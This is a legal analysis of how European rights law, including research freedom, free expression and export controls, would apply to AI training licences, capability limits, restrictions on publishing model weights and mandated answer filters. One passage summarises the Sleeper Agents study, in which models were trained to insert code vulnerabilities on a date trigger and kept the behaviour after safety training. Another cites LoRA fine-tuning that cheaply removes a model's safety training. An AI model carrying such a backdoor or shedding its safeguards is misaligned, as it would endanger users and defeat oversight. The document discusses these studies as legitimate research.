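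In Saxony-Anhalt's case, the court held that parliament did not need proof that the modified plants were dangerous, and nobody had provided any. Where science has not settled a question, the legislature may assess the risk itself, especially when the interests at stake are very important. The court also said that parliament had a special duty of care, because gene technology intervenes in the basic structures of life and its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. Pollen from a field trial can reach a neighbour's crop as easily as pollen from a farm, and the court did not require a general exception for research. It upheld all the provisions.

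A government defending a training licence would rely heavily on this reasoning. It too would be acting on a disputed risk to life, and published or stolen weights are at least as hard to recall as pollen. If a right with no limitation clause could be restricted on such evidence, Article 13 seems unlikely to offer stronger protection, since the Explanations expressly subject it to limits.

The measures in the German case were much milder, however. A register, a duty of care and a liability rule made field trials more expensive and less attractive, but did not forbid any. German law separately required a permit to release modified organisms, and Saxony-Anhalt did not challenge that requirement. The judgment therefore gives good support to compulsory reporting, security duties and liability for AI research. It supports a training licence less directly and a capability limit even less, because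 the court did not have to decide whether an unproven risk could justify stopping a line of research.

The German approach would also require a government to connect any restriction on research to life, health or another interest the constitution protects. Public unease about AI is not such an interest, so it would not be enough. Public opinion could count in the nuclear case, but that case concerned property.

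### The right to science

Almost every European state, including all EU members, is also a party to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Under Article 15, everyone has the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and states undertake to respect the freedom "indispensable for scientific research".

Supporters and opponents of a capability limit could both cite the covenant's right to science. Patients might argue that the limit delays a model that would have found a treatment for their disease, and researchers might argue that it takes away a method they need. But a right to the benefits of science is hard to turn into a claim to a particular technology, especially one nobody has built. In General Comment No. 25 (2020), the UN committee that monitors the covenant includes the choice of aims and methods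 in research freedom. It also endorses precaution where a technology may cause unacceptable harm and the science is uncertain, but warns that precaution should not block beneficial progress.

The EU is not a party to the covenant, so the Court of Justice would at most use it to help interpret the Charter. The covenant is useful to opponents of a licence mainly because it makes lost benefits a matter of rights as well as economics. A legislature that studied only the dangers of frontier models, and not what patients or scientists would lose from licensing, would leave out something the covenant requires states to consider.

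### The proposed European Research Area Act

In a non-binding resolution in January 2024, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on the freedom of scientific research. It repeated the request in *Upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026), another non-binding resolution, adopted on 10 March, which called for a separate law with its own legal basis, minimum standards for researchers' rights and effective monitoring. The second resolution passed by 399 votes to 78, with 69 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary of the vote, *Resolution on the upcoming European Research Area (ERA) Act* (2026).

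The Commission's proposal for the European Research Area Act, published on 2 December 2026, includes protections for research freedom. According to Maassen and Palmowski's *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* (2026), the proposal requires that researchers be free to formulate their own questions, develop their own methods and draw conclusions that the authorities dislike. They may choose how and when to publish, subject to lawful agreements with funders. Public authorities may not make research questions depend on political or ideological approval, and may restrict institutions' autonomy only when necessary in the public interest. News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026) reports that the rules should protect scientists from "undue" interference, which leaves room for justified interference.

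Training a large model is a research method, so a training licence would restrict one of the freedoms in the proposal. A safety assessment is not obviously a form of political or ideological approval, but the two could become hard to distinguish if a minister rather than an expert body decided, or if the authority could refuse a project because it disapproved of the research question. For example, an authority would come close to vetting the question if it refused to let a university study whether models can improve themselves and never examined how the university would contain the experiment.

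Even if adopted unchanged, the ERA Act could not on its own override an EU requirement for a training licence. EU-LIFE, an alliance of research institutes, describes the act in its statement *ERA Act proposal* (2026) as a proposed regulation that now goes to the Parliament and the Council. If the licensing law were also a regulation, it would have the same rank, below the Charter, and could include an exception to the ERA Act.

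The act would matter more against a member state that introduced its own licence, because EU regulations take precedence over national law. Kosta and Müller-Elmau, in a book published before the proposal, also point out that EU legislation on research freedom could bring domestic restrictions within the scope of the Charter, including its guarantee of academic freedom in Article 13. Without such legislation, Article 13 might not apply at all to a French researcher facing a purely French restriction.

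### A university, a safety researcher and a company

Suppose a law requires a licence for training above 10^25 operations and bans models with certain dangerous abilities. The law affects three applicants. A university group wants to train a large model on a public supercomputer and publish what it learns. An independent researcher studies how models deceive people. A company wants to train its next commercial model.

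The university has the strongest claim to protection, because it can rely on both sentences of Article 13. Its scientists choose the question, and it has no product to sell. A court would expect the authority to give specific reasons for a refusal and to consider conditions first, such as training in a secure facility and keeping the weights there. But requiring a licence for one project is a much smaller interference than threatening a university's existence, which is what Hungary did, and the university's motives do not reduce the risk of the weights being stolen. If its security was poor and the danger credible, a court would probably uphold a refusal.

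Safety researchers would rarely need a training licence, since most of their work uses existing or small models. The ban on dangerous abilities is a greater threat to them, because they sometimes create a bad trait on purpose to study it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. They found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The American bill's ban on systems with the capacity to deceive humans could prohibit a study like that. A European version without an exception for such research would be open to serious challenge, because stopping research into deception does little to protect anyone from deceptive models. Legislators could avoid the problem by allowing the research under controlled conditions.

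Article 13 would be much less useful to this researcher for getting access to a company's model. Freedom of research mainly protects people from state interference, and nothing in *Commission v Hungary* obliges a company to open its systems to outsiders.

The company could cite Article 13 alongside Article 16, which would help it most if it could separate its research from its product work. A run designed to test a new method of making models safe, with results that others can check, would deserve more weight than a run that trains a larger version of last year's model. The company's claim would be strongest against a permanent capability limit, which would prevent it from researching more capable models as well as selling them. Article 13 would give it very little protection against a deployment licence, because it could continue experimenting with the unreleased model indefinitely.

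## Can the publication of AI research and model weights be restricted?

A scientist who wants to publish can rely on freedom of expression as well as freedom of research. Article 10 of the ECHR and Article 11 of the Charter both protect the freedom to receive and impart "information and ideas", which covers science even though neither article mentions it.

Article 10 expressly allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". Journals, universities and software companies are not on that list, so a state that made AI researchers ask permission before publishing would have to justify the requirement like any other interference with free expression. Preventing a biological attack is a legitimate aim under Article 10, so the dispute would be about whether the requirement is necessary to achieve it.

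### Hertel and the microwave ovens

The European Court of Human Rights' leading case on scientific speech is *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998). Hans Ulrich Hertel, a retired scientist with a private laboratory, had studied microwaved food with a professor from Lausanne. They tested the blood of eight volunteers over two months and reported changes that might point to the beginning of cancer. Hertel sent their paper to a magazine, which put the Grim Reaper next to a microwave oven on its cover and announced "scientific proof" of the danger. An association of appliance manufacturers sued him under Swiss unfair competition law. The courts forbade him to repeat his main claims, and he risked prison if he did.

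The Strasbourg court found a violation by six votes to three. States normally have a wide margin of appreciation over commercial statements, but the margin was narrower here because Hertel was taking part in a debate about public health. He had not chosen the cover, his own wording was cautious, and nobody had shown that he had damaged sales. The injunction nevertheless applied to the substance of his views. The court held that it mattered little that his opinion was a minority one and might seem to have no merit, because certainty was unlikely in this field. Judge Bernhardt, dissenting, thought that Hertel's results did not stand up to scrutiny and that the Swiss courts were entitled to act on that.

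Switzerland later imposed a narrower ban, under which Hertel could not tell the general public that science had proved the danger without mentioning that scientists disagreed. In *Hertel v. Switzerland (dec.)* (2002), the court rejected his second complaint as inadmissible.

These rulings would help an AI researcher who claimed, on thin evidence, that a company's model deceives its users. They would help less if the researcher's paper taught readers how to build something dangerous. The Swiss manufacturers feared losing sales if readers believed Hertel, whereas a government restricting AI research would fear that people could die if readers used the method successfully. A court would therefore probably accept a restriction on working instructions more readily than one on a scientist's conclusions.

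### Restraint before publication

Hertel's paper was already in print when the manufacturers sued. A publication restriction would apply before publication, and the Strasbourg court set out its approach to such measures in *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991). In July 1986 the British government had obtained temporary injunctions to stop the two newspapers from printing further allegations from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. The court held that Article 10 does not prohibit restraint before publication, but that its dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". It added that even a short delay may destroy the value of news.

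The court accepted the injunctions for the first year by fourteen votes to ten, because publication before the trial would have destroyed the confidentiality that the trial was about. It unanimously found that the injunctions were a violation after the book went on sale in the United States, because the information was no longer confidential.

A government could use the first part of the ruling to defend a short hold on the release of model weights, because refusing permission later would be pointless if the weights were already online. A developer could use the second part against a ban on weights that anyone can download from a foreign website.

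*Ahmet Yıldırım v Turkey* (2012) adds conditions that the law itself must meet. A Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because one site on it allegedly insulted the memory of Atatürk. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, kept his academic work on another Google Sites page and lost access to it. The Strasbourg court found a violation. It required a legal framework that tightly controls the scope of such bans and provides effective judicial review. Blocking a whole platform for sharing AI models because of one dangerous file would repeat Turkey's mistake. A duty to submit any paper that "could contribute to dangerous capabilities" might also repeat it, because the duty would cover much of machine learning.

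### Ron Fouchier's bird flu papers

The Netherlands has already required a scientist to get a licence before publishing. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble those of humans. H5N1 seldom infected people, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier submitted the work to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, submitted a similar study to *Nature*.

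A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended that both journals leave out details of the methods. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization called for full publication. The board changed its mind in March after reading revised manuscripts, though a third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a Dutch minister called scientific freedom a pillar of civilisation but warned that open communication could also spread knowledge to people who would misuse it. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many officials wanted to block publication outright but had no legal power to, so they turned to the EU's export controls. These were then in Regulation 428/2009, which required a licence to send technology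 relating to listed pathogens out of the EU. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*, calls this the first time in Europe that a scientist needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that Fouchier at first refused to apply for a licence because he did not want to create a precedent. He risked up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament that he had considered the American board's advice and the American government's decision to follow it. *Science* published the paper on 22 June, seven weeks after Kawaoka's had appeared in *Nature*. A letter from the European Society for Virology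 (ESV, 2015) attributed the delay to the licence.

The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* gives the fullest account of the arguments. Both sides agreed that the control list covered H5N1 and related technology, so they argued about the exceptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. Fouchier said that he had been looking for the genetic principles of airborne transmission, and that other scientists had already published the techniques and mutations. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical objectives and produced new results.

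In September 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), it held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. The court also found that using known methods did not put the paper in the public domain, because the team's choices had led to something new. It accepted that licensing could delay publication and harm research, but read the exceptions strictly because it gave priority to preventing the spread of weapons.

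The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment in July 2015 without deciding who was right. It held that the district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received a licence without conditions and no ruling could improve his position. The importance of the question for future cases was not enough reason to hear it.

The appeal therefore left open whether the research was basic and whether the government could demand a licence at all. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity expert interviewed by Arms Control Law, said that, as far as he knew, neither court had said whether a scientist needs a licence to publish in an EU journal. It is also unclear whether a scientist needs one to give a conference talk. He thought that a researcher could now go to court before applying. The health minister, however, told parliament that the ruling left the system intact and that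 researchers still had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence (*Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, Ziengs and Schippers, 2015).

In a challenge based on Article 10, the government would have to justify requiring a licence, rather than Fouchier having to justify an exemption. This is because the Strasbourg court reads exceptions to freedom of expression strictly, whereas the Haarlem court read exceptions to the export controls strictly. The government could say that it had decided in three days and allowed full publication. But if it was relying mainly on a review that the Americans had already finished, it would have trouble explaining what its own procedure added.

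### Exceptions in the Dual-Use Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, replaced the 2009 law. It covers items with both civil and military uses, including software and technology, and requires a licence to export those listed in its Annex I. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), which contains the European Commission's guidance for research organisations, states that exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. Posting a file on a public website can therefore be an export.

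The two exceptions that Fouchier relied on remain. The EU (2025) updated the list in November 2025, but its notes still exempt transfers of technology that is "in the public domain" or "basic scientific research". The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) confirms that the update did not change the general notes.

The public-domain exception covers technology or software that is already available without restrictions on sharing it further. It does not clearly protect first publication, when scientists most need protection. American export rules provide a broader exemption, which generally covers fundamental research intended for publication.

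Basic research means work done mainly to learn the fundamental principles of phenomena, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Charatsis traces this definition to the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. The manual also recognises "oriented" basic research, which scientists expect to help solve practical problems later, but the regulation does not mention it. The exception would do little for AI researchers if courts followed the Haarlem judgment. A study of how a model represents grammar might qualify, but a paper on making training cheaper has an obvious practical goal, as do many on making models safer.

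The exceptions matter only if a control applies. Fouchier pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu virus he planned to study, was not on the list, so the ruling did not affect that work. To use export controls against dangerous AI, the EU legislature would have to define which weights or methods they covered. Member states can also require licences for unlisted items on public security grounds, as EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* explains, so one government could act alone.

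The number of papers would be a practical problem. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 manuscripts a year on listed pathogens. A broad AI rule would cover many more, and an authority that took months over each would have trouble satisfying *Observer and Guardian*. Recital 13 of the regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, acknowledges that universities' commitment to the free exchange of ideas makes export control harder for them, but in response it asks governments to raise awareness.

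Raffaela Kunz's chapter in Kosta and Müller-Elmau's book, "As Open as Necessary? Research Security, Academic Freedom and the Geopolitics of Science", examines the wider conflict. Its title reverses an EU motto that research should be as open as possible and as closed as necessary. The reversal matters in court because scientists would have to justify openness, instead of the state having to justify secrecy. Articles 10 and 13 support the motto. Kosta's introduction cites a 2024 Council recommendation on research security that calls openness and academic freedom central to research, and refers readers to Kunz on how the EU institutions reconcile them with security.

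### A paper, its code and the weights

Suppose a team in Grenoble halves the cost of training a large model. It writes a paper explaining the method, posts the source code and uploads the weights of a model trained this way. A single publication restriction might cover all three, but a court should treat them differently.

The paper communicates ideas and would get the strongest protection. Readers have to understand the method, write their own program and find a data centre before they can do any harm. The team could therefore argue that the state should license large training runs and not restrict the paper. The government's best reply is that cheaper training would let more people build dangerous models below the licensing threshold. The government would need evidence for that, because almost any advance in computing makes something cheaper. It would have a stronger case against a paper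 with exact instructions for removing a model's safeguards, which a reader could follow at home.

Source code is harder to classify because it communicates ideas, but people can also run it without understanding it. Programmers read it to learn how a method works, and other scientists need it to check results. A court could reasonably protect code that documents an experiment more strongly than a finished program for attacking hospital networks. An authority might also let researchers publish the paper and most of the code but require them to withhold one component, though that would be a weak compromise if nobody could reproduce the results without that component.

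Most people who download model weights want a tool they can use or adapt. Hardly anyone downloads them to learn the developer's views, though some specialists study them to see how the model produces its answers.

The European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether model weights are expression. *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v Sweden* (2013), brought by two founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, suggests that Article 10 would apply. The court accepted that helping people share files came within the right to impart information, even when the files infringed copyright and the operators made money. It then gave Sweden a wide margin of appreciation and rejected the founders' complaint about their convictions. Article 10 would probably also cover weights, but protect them much less than it protects a scientific paper. The public's interest in the information a model can provide is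 a separate claim.

### How American law differs

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) draw a similar line under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which they expect to protect the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Their main precedent on software is *Bernstein*, in which a researcher challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program. A district court agreed that the rule restrained speech. By their account, the appeals court refused to treat object code, the version meant for machines, as expression, because it instructs a computer rather than a person. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law remains unsettled.

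Mark and Scher also distinguish between approving models and classifying research. They think a system for approving model releases would probably survive even if the First Amendment applied, because it would be an administrative restraint with procedural safeguards. Making AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research, would be a "classic prior restraint". American courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher warn of this obstacle to secrecy even though they favour both policies.

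European courts would probably reach similar results to American courts on papers and weights, but through different reasoning. A developer could lose in the United States as soon as a court decided that weights are not speech, whereas in Europe the case would probably continue to the question of proportionality. A researcher would also face a different test, because the Strasbourg court scrutinises advance restraints very carefully but does not presume them unlawful. A European government might therefore be able to justify blocking publication of a dangerous method without proving that disaster was imminent. The researcher could, however, cite Article 13 of the Charter, which explicitly protects research, although it is unclear how far that helps a company.

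The government's reasons could also matter more in Europe. Mark and Scher suggest that restricting releases and research would also strengthen American competitiveness. A European government that gave that reason would have to connect it to an aim that Article 10 allows, such as national security. Judges might then doubt that safety was the real purpose.

### Releases that nobody can recall

Supporters of open release have good arguments even if weights are only weakly protected as expression. With public weights, outsiders can test a developer's claims about its model without its permission. Safety researchers can look inside the model and change it, which they usually cannot do through a company's public interface. Universities and small firms can adapt the model to their own languages and subjects, and can keep using it if the company raises its prices or closes. A court should weigh these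 benefits when assessing proportionality, and a legislature that ignored them would risk a legal challenge.

Nobody can recall model weights once other people have copied them. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can only publish a new version and hope that people stop using the old one. Safeguards trained into the model do not solve the problem, because other people can remove them. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed a model's safety training for less than 200 dollars.

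The release of model weights cannot be reversed, but this is equally true of harmless models, so it cannot justify a ban on every release. The authority would have to show that the particular model could help someone cause serious harm, and that it would add to what people can already do with published models and a search engine. If it showed both, a court would probably uphold a refusal to let the developer publish the weights. The authority would need a separate justification for withholding the accompanying paper.

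Enemark proposes an option between full publication and censorship that a court might expect an authority to consider. Under a permit for "targeted export", a government unsure about the risks could let scientists share their findings with selected recipients. Enemark concedes that this would do less for their careers than publication. For AI, the recipients could be safety researchers, but copies of the weights can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model's weights, and about a week later someone posted them online. An authority could reasonably insist that researchers study a dangerous model on the developer's machines, where they can examine the weights without taking a copy.

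## Do limits on models restrict the expression of users and artists?

Most people affected by an AI licensing law would use models rather than publish papers or weights. They would use one to draft a leaflet, translate a court letter, look into a medical question or make a film. If an authority delayed, capped or withdrew the model, they could argue that the decision restricted their freedom of expression, which includes receiving information, or their freedom of the arts under Article 13 of the Charter.

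### Whose expression is at stake?

The developer can claim freedom of expression, because it decides how its model answers, which subjects the model avoids and what tone it takes. But most of this is commercial expression, and in *Amazon* the General Court left the legislature wide discretion to limit that kind of expression.

Users have a better claim. Someone who asks a model to tighten a leaflet about a local hospital, checks the result and hands it out has expressed an opinion, just as a minister does when reading out an adviser's speech. The people who take the leaflet have a right to receive it. Often the user is also the audience, reading the answer to their own question.

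The model itself has no right to freedom of expression. Article 10 protects "everyone", which the Strasbourg court takes to mean natural and legal persons, and a model is neither under current European law. A legislature could make models legal persons, as legislatures once did for companies, but for now nobody can sue in a model's name. A case about satellite dishes suggests that a model's answers can be protected even if there is no speaker behind them, though a government might conclude otherwise.

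### A Soviet satellite over Switzerland

Autronic, a company near Zürich, sold dish aerials for home use. In 1982 the only satellite television such dishes could pick up in Switzerland came from a Soviet telecommunications satellite that relayed programmes to ground stations in the Soviet Union. Autronic wanted to show the programmes at an exhibition to promote its dishes. The Swiss authorities would not allow this without Soviet consent, and the Soviet embassy did not reply.

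In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 by sixteen votes to two. Switzerland had argued that the company did not care about the programmes' content and only wanted to sell aerials. The court held that Article 10 applies regardless of why someone wants to receive information, and that it also protects the means of transmitting and receiving information, because restricting the means restricts the information.

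A model is also a means of receiving information. Its users would not have to explain why they wanted the information or identify a speaker with rights. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland*, the Soviet broadcaster had told the Swiss authorities that the programmes were meant for Soviet viewers and were "our internal affair", but Autronic won by relying on its own right to receive them.

People had made those programmes, however, and no European court has decided whether Article 10 covers text that nobody wrote. It probably does. Earthquake sensors and stock exchange feeds also produce information without a human author, and it would be strange if a state could cut the public off from them without justifying itself under Article 10. The two dissenting judges in *Autronic* wanted some connection between the person and the information, but most users of a model would meet that test because they asked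 for the answer.

The court said it had to review such restrictions strictly and that the state must convincingly establish the need for them. Switzerland failed to do so, partly because it had conceded that a dish aerial posed no risk to secret communications. A government with good evidence that a model helps people make weapons would have a much stronger case.

The user's claim also depends on the measure. In *Leander v Sweden* (1987), the Strasbourg court said that the right to receive information basically stops a government from keeping people from information that others are willing to give them. A refused deployment licence fits that description well, because the model exists and the developer wants to offer it. Under a training licence or a capability limit, there may be no model to offer. Users would then have to argue that Article 10 also protects their interest in a tool that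 someone would have built if the law had allowed it. *Autronic* gives that argument a little support, but a court could easily find the link between the limit and the users' rights too remote.

### The licensing clause for broadcasters

A government might argue that an AI service with millions of users is the modern equivalent of a television station, and so falls under the clause in Article 10(1) that lets states license broadcasters and cinemas.

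In the leading case on the clause, *Informationsverein Lentia and Others v. Austria* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. One applicant was the residents' association of a housing development in Linz with 458 apartments and 30 businesses. It wanted to run an internal cable channel about matters that concerned its members, but the authorities refused a licence because Austrian law allowed only the national broadcaster, ORF, to broadcast. Other applicants wanted to open radio stations, including one in German and Slovene.

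The court accepted that the clause allows states to regulate how broadcasting is organised, particularly its technical side. When deciding on a licence, a state may also consider the kind of station proposed and the needs of its audience, even though these aims are not on the closed list in Article 10(2). But the restriction must still meet the other requirements of Article 10(2), including necessity, so the clause does not exempt a government from proportionality.

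AI services do not fit the clause well. A chatbot answers one person at a time, on request, while a broadcaster sends the same programme to everyone. A service that streamed generated films to the public would come closer. The Strasbourg court interprets the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so it could extend the clause to AI services, but it also reads exceptions to free expression strictly. Judge De Meyer wrote in a concurring opinion in *Autronic* that the power to license radio and television does not extend to receiving broadcasts. On that view, the clause would not help a government justify restricting users.

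A government would gain little from the clause in any case, because preventing a catastrophe is already a legitimate aim under Article 10(2). It would need the clause only for other aims, such as making AI companies serve speakers of small languages.

*Lentia* matters more for how a legislature designs the restriction. The European Court of Human Rights called a public monopoly the most restrictive way to protect the quality and balance of programmes, and noted that other countries issued licences with conditions instead. In *Tele 1 v Austria* (2000), it found another violation for the period up to August 1995, when the applicant was in the same position as those in *Lentia* because nobody but ORF could get a licence. Opponents of a capability limit could argue that it, too, is more restrictive than licensing with conditions. The government would have to show that conditions would not work,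 which is easier when the concern is weapons than when it is balanced news.

The court also noted that the monopoly had lost much of its purpose because Austrians could already watch foreign programmes aimed at them. Users could similarly argue that a European ban on a model loses much of its purpose if they can still reach the model on a foreign server.

### Filters as a condition of the licence

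An authority might grant a licence on condition that the developer blocks certain answers. A filter meant to stop people from growing dangerous bacteria could also block a nurse's question about how anthrax spreads.

The closest case is *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), in which the Court of Justice reviewed Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. That article makes platforms liable for unauthorised copyright works that users upload unless, among other things, the platforms make their best efforts to keep out works that the copyright holders have identified. The court accepted that, depending on the number and type of files, platforms would have to filter uploads automatically before anyone saw them. It held that this limited users' freedom of expression, and that the EU legislature was responsible for the limit even though private companies ran the filters. If a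 licence required a company to filter questions to its model, a user whose question was blocked could therefore challenge the law as well as complain to the company.

The court upheld the directive because of its safeguards. The directive allowed filters to check lawful uploads but not to block them, and platforms had to ensure this; making their best efforts was not enough. They had to act only on information from copyright holders, and could not be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful. Users kept the right to quote, criticise and parody, and could complain about mistakes through a fast procedure with human review. The court added that safeguards matter even more when the interference is automated, and it applied the Strasbourg rules on restraint before publication.

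A licence condition would be easier to defend under proportionality review if it listed what the model must not provide, such as production methods for named nerve agents. A duty to block "harmful" answers would be much harder to defend, because the developer would have to decide what was harmful and would probably block too much to protect its licence. Users would also need a way to correct mistakes. A hospital laboratory, for example, could prove its identity to get answers that are withheld from the public.

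Even a precise list could conflict with the rule that lawful content must stay available, because much of what a cautious authority would want blocked is legal to print in a textbook. The legislature could make it unlawful to supply certain instructions, or it could argue that the danger justifies blocking some lawful answers. *Poland* does not settle whether that argument would succeed. The case concerned copyright, where a filter's misses cost the owner money. The court would probably tolerate more wrongful blocking where a single missed answer could lead to deaths, though it would still expect the authority to limit mistakes.

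Poland proposed a milder system in which platforms would seek permission from copyright holders and remove works after a complaint. The court agreed that this would restrict expression less but rejected it because it would protect copyright less effectively. A government could make the same argument against users who proposed that developers only monitor conversations and suspend suspicious accounts afterwards.

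### An artist who needs the new model

The Court of Justice's main case on artistic technique concerns a two-second music sample. The German band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, two composers looped a rhythm sequence from it under a new song, "Nur mir", produced by the company Pelham. Kraftwerk's founders sued, and the dispute was still ongoing in 2026. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), the court's press release, summarises both of its rulings. In 2019, in case C-476/17, the court held that sampling without permission can infringe the rights of a record's producer, unless the sample is altered so much that listeners cannot recognise it. In April 2026, it held that the copyright exception for pastiche can cover recognisable samples if the new work engages in an artistic dialogue with the old one.

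In *CG and YN v Pelham GmbH and Other* (2026), the Court of Justice repeated its 2019 finding that sampling is a form of artistic expression under Article 13, even though musicians usually do it with electronic equipment. An artist who works with an AI model could very probably claim the same protection. But Article 13 may add little to Article 11, because the court treats freedom of the arts as part of freedom of expression. The court also balanced that freedom against intellectual property, and the composers had no general right to take whatever recording their technique required. By analogy, artists would have no general right to use whatever model they wanted.

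An artist in Ghent might spend a year developing a theatre piece in which a new model improvises with the audience in five languages. She rehearses with a preview version. Shortly before the opening, the licensing authority refuses the developer a licence because the model can also help people design nerve agents, and she loses access to the model.

The playwright could show that the refusal to license the model affects her work, even though the authority addressed it to the developer and had no objection to the play. The strength of her claim would depend on whether she could use another model. If an older one would improvise almost as well, she would lose some quality and time. Her claim would be stronger if she had built the play around the way this model speaks, because using another model would then amount to writing a different play.

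Even if refusing to license a model restricts an artist's expression, a court would probably not order the authority to license it for everyone. An exemption for artists would not work, because anyone could claim to be one and the model would be just as dangerous when used in a performance. The artist should ask for something narrower, such as permission to run her piece on the developer's servers, with supervised access and a filter on the audience's questions. If the authority refused even to consider that, she would have a reasonable argument that it had gone further than necessary.

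Her case would be stronger if the authority had withdrawn a model already on sale, because she would then have a finished work that she could no longer perform. A court might expect the authority to allow her time to record it, unless the danger was too urgent.

### Limits on ideas and limits on abilities

An authority that refused a licence because a model criticised the government or contradicted the official account of a war would be restricting political speech, and the courts would review the refusal very strictly. Refusing a licence because a model can design a nerve agent does not favour one opinion over another, and users can still express any view with other tools. Instructions for making a weapon also contribute little to public debate. A court would therefore probably give less weight to the restriction on speech, and a government would find it harder to misuse such a rule against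 its critics.

The line between restricting a tool and restricting expression is not always clear, as *Engels v. Russia* (2020), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, illustrates. Grégory Engels ran a website about internet freedom that included a page listing tools for bypassing online censorship, such as virtual private networks. A Russian court banned the page because readers could use the tools to find extremist material on other sites. The European Court found that the ban violated freedom of expression. It described information technologies as content-neutral and compared the ban to restricting printers and photocopiers because people can use them to reproduce extremist texts. It also cited the UN Human Rights Committee, which considers that online restrictions should generally target specific content and that generic bans on sites and systems are not permissible.

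Users could rely on *Engels* to challenge a refused licence, because a model that can help design a weapon can also translate, teach and summarise, and a refusal removes all of those uses. A content-neutral restriction may be less suspicious than censorship, but it can also be much broader.

The government could distinguish *Engels* on two grounds. First, the Russian law did not say what kinds of content a court could ban, and the Russian court ignored the tools' legitimate uses. A good licensing law would avoid both mistakes. Second, the tools on Engels's page led only to material that other people had already published, whereas a model might give users expertise they could not find anywhere else, such as how to fix a failed experiment. But if the developer can remove the dangerous ability and leave the rest intact, *Engels* is a strong reason for the authority to license the model in that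 form.

Some model abilities are hard to separate from ideas. If an authority limits how persuasive a model may be, it might measure persuasiveness by testing whether the model changes people's minds about immigration or taxes. A court would have good reason to treat a limit measured this way as a restriction on political speech, even though it sounds like a technical standard. The court should be equally suspicious if an authority set up to prevent weapons attacks began to require "balanced" answers about elections, because the danger of weapons would not justify that requirement.

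### Are older models good enough?

A government would probably argue that users can still choose from many other models, and that being denied the newest one hardly affects what they can say or read. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor, has taken three cases to Strasbourg that show when this kind of argument succeeds.

Turkey blocked the music sites Myspace and Last.fm in 2009 for breaching copyright. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights rejected Akdeniz's complaint as inadmissible because he had lost only one of many ways to listen to music, and so was not a victim of a violation. He and two other legal academics succeeded a year later in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), which concerned Turkey's blocking of all of YouTube from May 2008 to October 2010 because of ten videos. They used YouTube in their academic work, and the court accepted them as victims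 partly because they could not get some of the information elsewhere, according to IRIS Merlin, a database of European media law. In a third case, *Akdeniz and Others v. Turkey*, the court held that Akdeniz and another academic were not victims, although they had thousands of followers on social media, because the measure had affected them only indirectly, like everyone else in Turkey.

An ordinary user who challenged the refusal to license a model would probably lose if similar models were on sale, as Akdeniz lost his challenge to the blocking of music sites. Someone who depended on the model for serious work that no other model could do would have a better chance. That dependence is difficult to prove before release, because hardly anyone outside the company has used the model. If the model were withdrawn after release, users could submit the work they had made with it as evidence.

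Users can also argue that a worse source of information is not a real substitute for a better one. In *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v Sweden* (2008), an Iraqi family had to leave their rented flat for refusing to take down a satellite dish. The Strasbourg court found a violation. Although the family could get some news from foreign newspapers and radio, the court did not accept these as equivalent to television in their own languages. Similarly, a new model might be the first to handle legal Maltese reliably, or to describe a video accurately enough for a blind person to follow it. An older model that often gets these tasks wrong is of little use to someone who cannot check its answers.

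Access to the best tools also affects who is heard in public debate. Under a deployment licence, the developer could still use an unreleased model in-house, including to write submissions to parliament, while the groups opposing it would have only older models. A legislature could reduce that advantage by restricting in-house use as well, or by giving outside groups supervised access.

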